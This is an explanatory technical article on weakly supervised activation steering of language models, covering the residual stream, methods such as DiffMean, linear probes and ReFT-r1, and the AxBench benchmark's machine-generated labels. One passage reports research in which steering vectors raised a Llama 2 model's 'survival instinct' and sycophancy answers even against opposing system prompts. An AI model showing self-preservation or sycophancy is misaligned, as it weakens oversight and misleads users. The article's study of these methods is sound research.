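# Weakly supervised steering of language models: what the labels buy and where the methods fail

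## Three ways to control a language model: prompts, weights and activations

Steering a language model means changing what it writes by changing the numbers it computes to produce each word. Weakly supervised steering derives that change from a few dozen to a few hundred texts that take little effort to label. For example, someone who wants a model to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge collects some responses that mention it and some that don't, then works out how the model's internal numbers differ between the two sets. The labels are weak because another language model usually writes the examples, and each label covers a whole response without marking the words that matter.

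Steering competes with two older methods, prompting and fine-tuning. In prompting, a user puts an instruction into the model's input, while in fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to a landscape in which fine-tuning reshapes the ground, prompting changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path partway along.

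### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and a stack of layers processes these lists one layer at a time. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. All activations in a given model have the same length, which is 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) used this 1.5-billion-parameter model for many of its experiments.

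A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the list for "Gate" can take in something from the list for "Golden". A feed-forward network then works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites what is there. Each computes a new list of the same length and adds it on:

activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each layer takes the sum so far as input and adds its own output to it, which makes steering easy to implement. A vector (a list of numbers, seen as an arrow in space) that an experimenter adds after layer 13 has the same form as layer 13's own output, and all later layers receive it as part of their input.

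After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final token's activation, λ, and a stored vector for the candidate token, γ(y). The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Adding a vector v to λ therefore multiplies the odds of token y₁ against token y₂ by exactly exp(v·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₂))). Steering almost always happens at an earlier layer, where no such formula holds because the remaining layers transform the edit non-linearly, so its effects have to be measured.

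### A concept as a direction

The basic intervention replaces an activation h with h + αw. The steering vector w is a direction that represents the concept, and α sets how far to move along it.

For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (3, 1), and the steering vector is w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The dot product h·w is 2.6, which measures how far h extends along w. Adding αw with α = 5 gives the new activation (3 + 3, 1 + 4) = (6, 5), whose dot product with w is 7.6, higher by exactly 5. The part of h at right angles to w doesn't change. With α = −5, the new activation is (0, −3) and the dot product falls to −2.4, which should make the concept appear less often.

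The steering factor is the number a user turns up or down. In the simplest methods, it is α itself. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning, calculates α by multiplying the factor by the concept's largest activation in the evaluation data. If that maximum were 10, a factor of 0.5 would give the α = 5 of the example.

This arithmetic requires a direction for "Golden Gate Bridge", and the existence of one is an assumption. The linear representation hypothesis is the general form of that assumption, that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates a formal definition by Park and colleagues for yes-or-no attributes, which requires that moving an activation along the attribute's direction raise the probability of the attribute: Pr(m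 = 1 | ℓ + αℓ̄) > Pr(m = 1 | ℓ), where ℓ is the activation and ℓ̄ the direction for attribute m.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is that an activation is a weighted sum of concept directions. The second, linear accessibility, is that a dot product or similar readout can recover a single concept from that sum. Adding a steering vector relies mostly on the first claim, while detecting a concept relies mostly on the second. The paper finds that even when both hold, a model can represent exponentially many concepts relative to its number of neurons.

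A space of 1,600 dimensions holds only 1,600 directions at exact right angles, so if a model stores more than that, some of them must overlap. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes the usual account, called superposition, in which the model packs concepts into almost-orthogonal directions, with some interference between them. Steering along one direction therefore also pushes the activation slightly along others. If two unit-length directions have a dot product of 0.1, an edit of α = 5 along one shifts the activation by 0.5 along the other.

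The evidence for linear structure is considerable but uneven. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found linear representations of place and time, and Marks and Tegmark, who found a direction that separates true statements from false ones across topics. Other researchers have found features that no single direction captures. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ over which representations count as the same. Ostermann and colleagues make a weaker claim, that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work. That seems the right standard for control, and whether it holds has to be tested for each concept and layer.

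### What the methods change

**Prompting** adds text to a model's input without changing the model itself. The text may be an instruction or a few worked examples, and developers often place it in a system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the conversation. For their benchmark, Wu and colleagues had a language model write a prompt for each concept, then placed that prompt before the user's request.

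**Full fine-tuning** continues training on example responses and lets every weight move. The result is a new model as large as the old one.

**LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the corrected matrix as W₀ + BA, where W₀ is the original matrix, B is tall and thin, and A is short and wide. For a 1,600 by 1,600 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 2.56 million numbers, while a rank-1 correction (one column in B, one row in A) adjusts 3,200. On GPT-3, using rank 4 and correcting only some of the attention matrices reduced the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

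**LoReFT**, or low-rank linear subspace representation fine-tuning, learns a correction to activations instead. The weights stay frozen, and at chosen layers and token positions the method replaces h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are a few directions, Rh is the activation's current position along them, and Wh + b is a learned target position. In the two-number example, if R has the single row (0.6, 0.8), then Rh = 2.6. If the learned target is 7.6, the edit adds 5w and gives (6, 5), as before. An activation already at its target is left unchanged, whereas plain addition would move it another 5 units. Plain addition is the special case in which W equals R, so Wh and Rh cancel and only the constant b remains. *ReFT* (2024), which introduced the method, reports 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters than LoRA.

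**Sparse autoencoders** (SAEs) provide steering vectors without concept labels. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of features, while a penalty keeps most features at zero. A language model then writes a short description of each feature, and a user can choose a suitable feature and add its direction to the activations as a steering vector.

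### Why edit activations at all

According to Wu and colleagues, people turn to steering because of four complaints about prompting and fine-tuning: users can circumvent them with jailbreaks (inputs designed to defeat a model's restrictions), further training can undo them, they depend on the quality of a dataset, and nobody can directly inspect what they did to the model. Steering is said to have four advantages in response, some stronger than others.

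The first is inspection. A steering vector is a single explicit object, and its dot product with each token's activation shows where in a text the concept is present. This helps only to the extent that the vector represents the concept it is labelled with. Ostermann and colleagues themselves warn that a successful intervention can give a misleading sense of understanding, since changing a behaviour does not explain the reasoning behind it.

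Activation steering is easy to reverse, but so are the other methods except full fine-tuning. Removing the steering vector restores the original model exactly, as does deleting a prompt. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting the LoRA update BA also restores the original weights.

A better argument for steering is that users can adjust its strength numerically, which they can't do with a written instruction. They can set the multiplier α to 2 or 2.5, or make it negative. The usable range is limited, though. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) found that larger multipliers degraded the text, as judged by both human readers and GPT-4, and restricted the range accordingly.

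The last advantage of steering is that it adds no text to the input, so a later message has no instruction to contradict. In the same experiments, Panickssery and colleagues built vectors for seven behaviours in Llama 2 13B Chat and measured the probability of the matching answer on 50 multiple-choice questions per behaviour. When a system prompt told the model to do the opposite, adding the vector still raised this probability for six of the seven behaviours, including from 0.26 to 0.54 for "survival instinct". The probability fell slightly for sycophancy, from 0.60 to 0.57.

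Without any opposing prompt, the vector alone scored higher than a supportive system prompt alone on four behaviours and lower on three. Combining the two did best on five. The test questions used the same A-or-B format as the examples used to build the vectors, which favours the vectors, and the experimenters, not a determined user, wrote the opposing prompts. The results therefore support using steering alongside prompting more than using it as a replacement.

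Unlike prompting, steering also requires access to a model's activations, to read and change them while it runs. Most customers of commercial models do not have this access, so research concentrates on openly downloadable families such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

### From single sentences to a common benchmark

Before large language models existed, researchers had found directions along which they could move an image generator to make faces smile. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, looked for something similar in a frozen text model. For each target sentence, they used gradient descent to search for one vector that would make the smallest GPT-2 (12 layers, 768 numbers per activation) produce that sentence. This worked almost perfectly in the middle layers, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with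 the target text. It failed at the output end, just before the model scores its vocabulary, with a BLEU of about 7.

Their second experiment is a closer precursor of the methods here. They took 100 labelled restaurant and business reviews per sentiment, averaged the vectors for each class and subtracted one mean from the other. Adding the difference could turn "the desserts were very bland" into "very tasty". The results were comparable to those of several purpose-built systems and were still competitive with ten examples per class. Adding large multiples of the difference produced repetitive text, such as "bitter and bitter taste is bitter".

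Turner and colleagues dropped the search. They ran the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the activations and added the scaled difference while the model processed new text. A vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL use wedding-related words in more than 90% of completions at the best layer, against about 2% without it. A single pair of prompts is a noisy basis, however, and Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of contrasting pairs instead. (Later papers often cite their work as Rimsky et al., 2024.)

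*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the wider field and divided it into reading concepts from activations and controlling behaviour through them. It reported a gain of 18.1 percentage points over the model's unaided accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In 2024, *ReFT* returned to optimisation, this time over whole training sets, and compared the results with LoRA on standard tasks.

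By then there were many methods, but they were hard to compare because each group had picked its own behaviours, models and measures. Few groups tested against a well-written prompt. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to evaluate prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the same 500 concepts, and prompting performed best. Their training data had 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without, and each example generated by a language model cost less than $0.00006. With labels this cheap, the question is whether editing activations can control a model as well as prompting or fine-tuning can.

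## What is weak about the supervision

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with the right answer, such as photographs marked "tree" or "no tree". Supplying those answers costs money, so researchers have long studied what a program can learn from worse ones. *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* (Zhi-Hua Zhou, 2018) sorts these into three kinds.

Supervision is incomplete when only a small part of the training data has labels. It is inexact when the labels are coarser than the task requires, for example when annotators note that a photograph contains a dog but don't outline the dog. It is inaccurate when some labels are wrong, perhaps because an annotator was careless or the photograph was hard to classify. Zhou adds that these problems often occur together. Labels for steering are usually inexact and sometimes inaccurate. Whether they are also incomplete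 depends on how strictly one defines the word.

### Between full supervision and none

Full supervision for the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge would require a large set of responses in which people had marked every token that refers to the bridge and checked each other's marks. AxBench's training responses average about 102 tokens, so the 144 examples for a single concept contain nearly 15,000 tokens, and annotators would have to repeat this work for each new concept. Fine-tuning on ordinary task data doesn't need marks on single tokens, but Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) say in *Steer Like the LLM* that aligning a model by fine-tuning typically takes a significant amount of human-annotated data, which makes the approach less flexible.

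SAEs are at the other extreme, since they learn without concept labels and their features get descriptions only after training. Wu and colleagues instead start with a description and have a language model write examples of it. Someone therefore has to name the concept in advance, and the result depends on how well the model writes examples, whereas the SAE approach depends on how well a model recognises what a feature responds to.

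There is no settled term for methods that fall between full supervision and none. AxBench (Wu et al.) introduces a steering method, ReFT-r1, and calls it "weakly-supervised" in the abstract, a term the 2025 ICML version keeps. Elsewhere the paper classes the same method as "supervised dictionary learning". Both terms are defensible, since every example has a concept label, which makes the method supervised, but the label covers a whole response, which makes the supervision weak.

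"Weak" describes the labels, not the algorithm. In AxBench, LoRA and full fine-tuning train on the same 72 positive responses per concept as ReFT-r1, so in this sense they are weakly supervised too. A linear probe, a simple classifier that scores one activation at a time, would be fully supervised with the same algorithm if annotators had marked its tokens by hand.

### From a description to 144 examples

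Wu and colleagues generate data from a description of a few words, using the Golden Gate Bridge as their example. For the benchmark's own concepts, they took the descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that lists SAE features. Language models, mostly GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o-mini, had written these descriptions as well.

To produce positive examples for a concept, the pipeline first has GPT-4o-mini assign the concept to a genre (text, code or math). It then draws 72 instructions at random from that genre's pool of ordinary requests, which come from existing datasets. One is "Why do some people select private schools over public schools?" GPT-4o-mini answers each instruction and works the concept in, so an answer about private schools might compare the fees with the toll on the Golden Gate Bridge. It is told to avoid copying the words of the concept's description where possible, and to relate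 the response to the concept even if the whole is not fully coherent.

The model to be steered, here Gemma, writes the 72 negative examples by answering instructions from all three genres (70% text, 15% code, 15% math), with no concept mentioned in its prompt. Because these answers don't depend on the concept, Wu and colleagues reuse them across concepts to save money. Their training set for 500 concepts has 36,216 examples, made up of 72 positives for each concept and 216 negatives shared by all of them. Without sharing, it would have needed 72,000 examples.

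Wu and colleagues put the cost of 144 training examples at about $0.008 per concept, or about $4 for 500 concepts. The examples are cheap because GPT-4o-mini cost $0.60 per million output tokens when they used it, between December 2024 and January 2025.

The data for testing concept detection are harder than the training data because they include hard negatives. To create these, GPT-4o-mini lists up to ten words related to the concept, the pipeline keeps those with several meanings, and GPT-4o-mini then writes responses that use one of them in a sense unrelated to the concept. For the Golden Gate Bridge, a hard negative might be an answer about the card game bridge.

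The training set has no such near misses, so a direction that responds to every kind of bridge, or to San Francisco in general, can fit the training labels as well as one specific to the Golden Gate Bridge. The 144 examples could distinguish these directions only if one of the shared negatives happened to mention another bridge or the city.

### Which tokens carry the concept

Zhou formalizes inexact supervision as multi-instance learning. Annotators label a bag of instances, and a bag counts as positive if at least one instance in it is positive, though nobody knows which. In his example, drug discovery, a molecule can take many shapes, and chemists may know that it works as a drug without knowing which shape is responsible.

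A labelled response is a bag of tokens. Wu and colleagues treat it this way in their definition of concept detection, where a response's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. (Their results section describes taking the average instead.)

Suppose a response has 100 tokens and 6 of them mention the bridge. A method that copies the response's label to every token, as AxBench's linear probe does, mislabels the other 94. With 72 such positive responses and 72 negative ones of the same length, 6,768 of the 14,400 token labels are wrong, or 47%. All the errors are in the positive responses, because no token in a negative response mentions the bridge.

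Labels this bad can still be useful. Tokens that mention the bridge occur only in positive responses, so their label is always positive. Each positive response contains 94 ordinary tokens and each negative one contains 100, so about 48% of ordinary tokens are labeled positive. A probe that fits these frequencies scores bridge tokens higher than ordinary ones, which is what detection requires.

The same cancellation helps DiffMean, which computes a steering vector by subtracting the mean activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. Let d be the difference between the average bridge token and the average ordinary token. DiffMean would recover d from perfect token labels, and it recovers 0.06d from response-level labels. Both vectors have the same direction, so rescaling the second gives d.

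This argument assumes that ordinary tokens look the same in both sets, which is doubtful in AxBench. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives, under instructions to use plain text, while Gemma wrote the negatives in its usual style. If the two styles differ by an average of s at every token, DiffMean recovers 0.06d + s. A style difference one seventeenth as large as the concept difference would then contribute as much to the vector as the bridge does. Concepts in the code genre have a further difference between the sets, because all their positives answer coding requests and, on the stated proportions, most of their negatives do not.

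Collecting more responses of the same kind wouldn't remove s, because it is present in all of them. *Safe Weakly Supervised Learning* makes the broader point that adding weakly labelled data can lower performance, although more data normally helps in supervised learning.

The size of this problem in AxBench is unclear. One of its detection baselines, which counts words and ignores activations, reached an average AUROC of 0.914, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen positive response above a randomly chosen negative one about 91% of the time. Wu and colleagues say that this baseline exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. But the concept's vocabulary also separates positive from negative responses, and the score doesn't show how much each of these two factors contributes.

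The invented case also overstates the mislabelling somewhat. Attention carries information forward, so tokens after "Golden Gate Bridge" may have activations that still reflect the bridge. Some concepts, such as a cheerful tone, can also run through a whole response, so the response-level label is nearly right for every token. For this situation, Zhou mentions versions of multi-instance learning in which every instance contributes to the label of the bag.

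AxBench probably leans towards the harder case. Its concepts come from automatic descriptions of SAE features, which Wu and colleagues say are often skewed towards concepts tied to single tokens and miss higher-level abstractions. Many of its concepts will therefore occupy only a small part of each response.

Methods that learn by imitation get more exact guidance from a response. Fine-tuning trains a model to assign a high probability to each next token in the example, and the correct token is known at all 100 positions. ReFT-r1 uses the same objective and adds a mechanism for finding the relevant tokens by itself. But most of those 100 targets concern ordinary wording, and no label separates them from the 6 that matter.

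### Labels that nobody checked

A positive label in AxBench means that Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to include the concept. The steps they list for building the training set don't include checking that it did. GPT-4o-mini might leave out an awkward concept or refer to it so loosely that a reader would miss it.

Negative labels can also be wrong, because Gemma may mention the concept by chance. This is unlikely for the Golden Gate Bridge. But one of the sample concepts Wu and colleagues list is "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", and it's hard to imagine answering many questions without making such a statement. For a concept this broad, many of the shared negatives must actually be positives.

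Zhou describes two standard responses to wrong labels. One is to look for suspicious examples, such as those whose neighbours have a different label, and remove or relabel them. The other, common when paid online workers supply the labels, is to have several people label each example and take a majority vote. Voting works well when the workers make independent mistakes. Most of the theory Zhou cites similarly assumes that errors are random.

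A teacher model (the model that writes the examples) is likely to make a different kind of mistake. Another of the sample concepts is "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts", which could mean square roots, the solutions of an equation, or both. If GPT-4o-mini takes it to mean square roots, it may do so in all 72 responses. Because those responses come from one model rather than 72 people, a majority vote among them would confirm the misreading.

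The evaluation might not expose the mistake either, because AxBench also uses GPT-4o-mini to score the steered outputs. If the judge interprets the concept description in the same narrow way, a vector that makes Gemma write about square roots could receive full marks for the concept. Using a different model as judge, or having people score a sample of the responses, would be a better safeguard.

Heyman and Vandeputte check their training examples with two judges, one for whether a response shows the desired property and one for whether it is coherent, and can filter out responses that fail. The property score also sets the strength of the intervention during training, so a response that expresses the property weakly is matched with a weaker intervention. These checks handle cases where the teacher plainly failed or only partly succeeded, but they don't help if the judge makes the same misreading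 as the teacher.

### Few labels, but no unlabelled pool

Zhou defines incomplete supervision as learning from a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one. AxBench's supervision is not incomplete by this definition. The training set for each concept is small, at 144 examples, but all of them are labelled, and DiffMean and ReFT-r1 use no other examples.

One method in the benchmark does fit the definition reasonably well. Besides choosing SAE features by their written descriptions, Wu and colleagues tried using the labelled examples to find the feature whose strength best separated positives from negatives. The SAE had already learned its features from a large amount of unlabelled data, so the labels were needed only to pick one of them.

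In a looser sense, all steering relies on unlabelled data. Zhou explains that if data fall into clusters, unlabelled examples show where the clusters are, and a few labels are then enough to name them. Training a language model on ordinary text may play the same role. If the trained model already has a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, a few dozen examples may be enough to find it, though they could hardly teach an untrained model about the bridge. This analogy is not an established result, and it assumes that the concept corresponds to a direction.

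### Prompting passed on through examples

The teacher model gets the concept from a prompt very similar to the one AxBench uses for prompt steering. Gemma is instructed there to include content related to the concept, even where it seems out of context. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives an example in which the instruction is to include references to programming constructs and data structures, and the request is "How can I make a cake?"

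To make training data, the experimenters give GPT-4o-mini a request and a short description of the concept, and ask for a response that combines them. Prompt steering gives the same description directly to Gemma, whereas in weakly supervised steering the experimenters look for a vector that makes Gemma produce text similar to GPT-4o-mini's responses. Heyman and Vandeputte likewise describe ReFT-r1 as trained to maximise the likelihood of responses generated through prompt steering.

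Much of the supervision is therefore prompting passed on through examples, which puts the vector at a disadvantage. A prompted model has the description available while it writes, whereas the vector depends on 72 attempts to follow that description. The vector can't reflect anything in the description that is missing from those attempts, and it has to express the rest as a single direction.

The trained intervention might still do better than the prompt it imitates, for two reasons. First, the teacher can be more capable than the model being steered. GPT-4o-mini, for example, may be better than a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model at working a bridge into an answer about school fees. Second, experimenters can keep only the successful responses. Heyman and Vandeputte, whose method learns from the model's own prompted responses, suggest that this filtering may allow the intervention to surpass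 the prompt.

Steering data can come from existing text instead of a prompted model. Subramani and colleagues, for example, used restaurant and business reviews for their sentiment vectors. But existing texts with suitable labels are available only for sentiment and a few other common properties. No one is likely to have a labelled collection for "Layout attributes in a UI design context", one of AxBench's sample concepts. For arbitrary concepts, the practical option is to ask a language model for the data.

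### What each training signal supplies

Labelled responses are the main training signal in AxBench, but experimenters can derive several others from a description of the concept. These signals differ in how much information they provide about the concept and how much computation they require.

| Signal | What it supplies | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Concept description | A few words that name the property. Enough for prompting, and the starting point for the other signals. | One line of text |
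| Contrasting prompts | Two short inputs that differ in the concept, and so a difference between two sets of activations | Two runs of the model per pair, with no responses to generate. One pair gives a noisy direction. |
| Labelled responses | Whole texts with and without the concept, but no indication of where it occurs | About $0.008 per concept in AxBench, for 144 examples |
| Preference pairs | Two responses to the same instruction, of which only one contains the concept | A second response for each positive example |
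| A prompted model's activations | A target for each token of a response, at each layer | A response written under the prompt, then runs over it with and without the prompt. Requires access to activations. |
| Judge scores | A grade for a finished response, which can filter examples or compare settings | One or more calls to a language model per response |

One weakness of AxBench's data is that the positive and negative responses answer different instructions. Preference pairs address this. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes the 72 instructions behind each concept's positive responses and generates a second response to each, without the concept. Because both responses in a pair answer the same instruction, differences in subject and genre largely cancel. A difference in style may remain if different models write the two responses.

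A prompted model's activations can show where in a response the prompt has an effect, which a response-level label can't. Heyman and Vandeputte compare the activations for the same response with and without the steering prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, prompts that called for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. This gives a training target that varies by token without token-level annotation. But the target includes everything the prompt changed, some of which may have little to do with the concept.

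Judge scores are less informative than they look in the table, because a single number for a finished text doesn't show how to improve it. They also take more model calls to produce than the training examples. To choose a steering factor for one concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 values on five instructions each and had the judge give three separate scores to every response. That took 210 calls, and in each one the judge wrote an explanation before its score. Writing the 72 positive responses took about a third as many calls.

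## How labelled text becomes a steering vector

Wu and colleagues compare six methods for turning labelled responses into a steering vector w. All six use h·w as a token's detection score and steer by adding αw to h at every token. Five of them scale w to length 1, so α alone sets the size of the edit. The exception is the supervised steering vector, which they found hard to steer with at a fixed length.

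The methods differ mainly in whether they apply the edit while finding w. For DiffMean, PCA, linear artificial tomography and the linear probe, the experimenter runs the unmodified model over the labelled texts, stores the activations at one layer and calculates w from them. The supervised steering vector and ReFT-r1 apply the edit during training and adjust w according to its effect on the model's output. This takes more computation because every adjustment requires a forward and backward pass through the remaining layers.

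### Directions calculated from recorded activations

**DiffMean** is the difference between the two average activations:

w = (1/n⁺) Σ h⁺ − (1/n⁻) Σ h⁻

The sums run over all tokens in the positive or negative texts, and n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of those tokens, so a 200-token text has twice the influence of a 100-token one. In AxBench, a text consists of the instruction followed by the response, so the average also includes the instruction's tokens, although the concept appears only in the response.

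**PCA**, or principal component analysis, uses the positive texts alone. It subtracts their mean activation h̄ from each activation and finds the direction along which the results vary most:

w = the unit vector u that maximises Σ (u·(h − h̄))²

This works if the contrast between bridge tokens and ordinary tokens is the largest source of variation in the texts. If nouns differ more from punctuation than bridge tokens differ from everything else, PCA returns the direction that separates nouns from punctuation. The formula also doesn't determine whether u or −u points towards the concept, since both capture the same variance. Adding the negative texts doesn't solve these problems, and Wu and colleagues found no significant difference when they added them.

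**Linear artificial tomography** (LAT), which comes from Zou and colleagues, applies PCA to differences between activations. In AxBench's version, the experimenter shuffles all activations, positive and negative, into random pairs and computes for each pair

δ = (hᵢ − hⱼ) / ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

The vector w is the top principal component of these differences. Subtraction cancels what all activations share, and dividing by the length stops a few very large activations from dominating. With balanced data, about half of the pairs contain one positive and one negative activation.

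But the labels don't determine which activations are paired, or which member of a pair comes first. The difference between two random activations varies along the same directions as a single activation, with twice the variance. Without the division, LAT would therefore find the same direction as PCA on the whole dataset, apart from sampling noise. In this form LAT, like PCA, makes almost no use of the labels.

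**The linear probe** does use them. It converts the dot product into a probability, p = 1/(1 + exp(−h·w)), and chooses w to minimise the average over all tokens of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the token comes from a positive text and 0 if it comes from a negative one. Each token pulls on w in proportion to its error, y − p, so tokens that the probe already classifies correctly and confidently have little influence.

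The probe is closely related to DiffMean. If training starts from w = 0, every token has p = 0.5, so with equal numbers of positive and negative tokens, the first step of gradient descent points exactly along the mean difference. Later steps adjust w to classify better, which doesn't necessarily make it a better steering vector.

### Directions trained on the model's output

**The supervised steering vector** (SSV) is a list of numbers that training adjusts directly. During training, the edit is h + w at every token. The model receives an instruction x and the first t − 1 tokens of a positive response, and training raises the probability that it assigns to the correct next token y_t:

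minimise over w: −Σ log P(y_t | y_<t, x; h ← h + w)

Wu and colleagues omit the minus sign from their formula for this loss. Minimising the expression as printed would make the positive responses as unlikely as possible. This is a misprint, since they describe the method as maximising the probability of those responses and include the sign in their formula for ReFT-r1.

Subramani and colleagues had searched for a vector in much the same way, but for one target sentence at a time. SSV trains a single vector on all the positive responses for a concept, so the vector can lower the loss by encoding any feature those responses share, including the teacher model's plain formatting or its usual way of opening an answer. Wu and colleagues multiply the vector by α when steering, as they do for the other methods, so its strength may differ from what it was in training.

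**ReFT-r1** adds a detector to this. It first calculates a score for each token,

aᵢ = ReLU(h_i·w)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then averages the k highest scores in the text and uses the result as the strength of the edit:

hᵢ → hᵢ + s w, where s = (sum of the k highest scores) / k

The loss has two parts:

−Σ log P(y_t | y_<t, x; with the edit) + λ × (sum of the scores outside the top k)

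The settings k and λ determine how many tokens may contribute to the strength and how heavily the loss penalises scores elsewhere.

For example, take the text "Crossing the Golden Gate costs money", with one token per word and k = 2. Suppose the dot products with w at some stage of training are −0.4, 0.1, 2.0, 1.6, 0.0 and 0.3.

| Token | h·w | After ReLU | Role in the loss | h·w after the edit |
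|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | −0.4 | 0 | none | 1.4 |
| the | 0.1 | 0.1 | penalty | 1.9 |
| Golden | 2.0 | 2.0 | sets the strength | 3.8 |
| Gate | 1.6 | 1.6 | sets the strength | 3.4 |
| costs | 0.0 | 0 | none | 1.8 |
| money | 0.3 | 0.3 | penalty | 2.1 |

The top two scores average (2.0 + 1.6)/2 = 1.8, so all six tokens move by 1.8w. Because w has length 1, every dot product rises by 1.8. The scores of "the" and "money" add up to 0.4, which contributes 0.4λ to the loss.

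Training can identify "Golden" and "Gate" as the relevant tokens even though no label marks them. The strength s depends on w only through the two highest-scoring tokens. If a stronger edit would make the rest of the response more likely, gradient descent increases s by turning w towards the average activation of "Golden" and "Gate". The penalty turns w away from "the" and "money". At the next step, "Golden" and "Gate" score further above the other tokens.

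Early in training, w is nearly arbitrary, so the top two tokens might just as well be "costs" and "money", and training would then turn w towards those. But the next response may be about private schools and contain neither word, whereas all the positive responses should mention the bridge. Over many responses, the directions that recur add up and the others mostly cancel.

This process picks out tokens that help predict the teacher model's responses, which aren't necessarily the tokens a person would mark. Wu and colleagues describe ReFT-r1 as combining the objectives of the probe and SSV, yet its loss contains no classification term. A phrase that the teacher uses in most positive responses could be as useful for prediction as the bridge. A fixed k suits concepts that occupy a few tokens, but for a cheerful tone, the penalty would fall on many tokens that express the concept.

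After training, Wu and colleagues drop the top-k rule and add αw at every token, as with DiffMean. The detector therefore affects which direction ReFT-r1 learns but doesn't switch the edit on or off during generation.

### Why a good detector can be a poor steering vector

A direction w can work well for detection and badly for steering, or the reverse. Detection depends on how well w separates the model's activations on positive texts from those on negative texts, whereas steering depends on a causal effect, which is how adding w to an activation changes what the later layers do.

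Suppose activations have two coordinates. The positive activations average 1 higher than the negative ones on the first coordinate and the same on the second, so the mean difference is δ = (1, 0). Within each class, each coordinate is normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9.

DiffMean scores an activation by its first coordinate alone. On that coordinate, the class means are one standard deviation apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.76.

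The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it can't separate them on its own. But it predicts most of the random variation in the first coordinate, so a detector can use it to cancel that variation. Multiplying δ by the inverse of the covariance matrix gives the best linear detector, which points along (1, −0.9). Its score, h₁ − 0.9h₂, still differs by 1 between the class means, but its variance within each class is only 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19. The means are now 2.3 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC rises to about 0.95.

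Steering with this detector moves the activation by −0.9 along the second coordinate for every unit along the first. Suppose the first coordinate affects whether the later layers produce a mention of the bridge, and the second affects how formal the text is. The steered text then mentions the bridge more but also becomes much less formal, even though formality is unrelated to the concept.

The edit also produces unusual activations. In the data, the two coordinates nearly always rise and fall together, but the edit raises one and lowers the other. Relative to the spread within a class, a shift of (1, −0.9) is 4.2 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for (1, 0). Few activations like that reached the later layers during training, so it is harder to predict how those layers will respond.

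This example shows that a better detector can be a worse steering vector, but it doesn't explain any particular benchmark result. In AxBench, the probe is also one of the best detectors and one of the weakest steering methods, but DiffMean detects concepts about as well as the probe does. In the example, DiffMean is a much worse detector than the probe. To show that correlated coordinates caused the probe's poor steering in AxBench, someone would have to measure those correlations in Gemma and test the effect of removing them.

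### When the mean difference is the safest choice

The detector (1, −0.9) would be the better steering vector if the later layers also calculated the concept as h₁ − 0.9h₂. Experimenters usually don't know how those layers calculate it, and Belrose proves in a blog post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, that the mean difference is then the best choice.

The proof assumes that a concept is either present or absent, and that the model represents its own version of the concept by a linear score, η(h) = β·h + c, with β unknown. The model's version may differ from the labelled one. Labels for truth, for example, may reflect common misconceptions. The only connection Belrose assumes between the two versions is that η predicts the labels better than any constant guess, and she calls such a predictor admissible.

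It follows that β·δ must be positive. If it were zero or negative, the average score would be no higher for positive activations than for negative ones. With a convex loss, such as the one used for the probe, replacing every score by its class average can't increase the expected loss. Replacing both class averages by the overall average can't increase it either, because this raises the positive average and lowers the negative one, or leaves both unchanged. The resulting constant guess would do at least as well as η, which contradicts the assumption.

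Adding a step of size a along a direction u changes the model's score by a(u·β). Every admissible β has a positive dot product with δ, so a positive step along δ always raises the score. For any other direction, some admissible β makes the step lower the score. In the two-coordinate example, β = (1, 2) has a positive dot product with δ, so it is admissible with suitable scaling. Its dot product with the detector is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so a positive step along the detector would move the model away from the concept.

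The mean difference is safer, but it can raise the score less than the detector does. If β is (1, −0.9), a step of length 1 raises the score by 1 along the mean difference and by 1.35 along the detector. When β is known, the best direction is β itself, as Belrose also points out.

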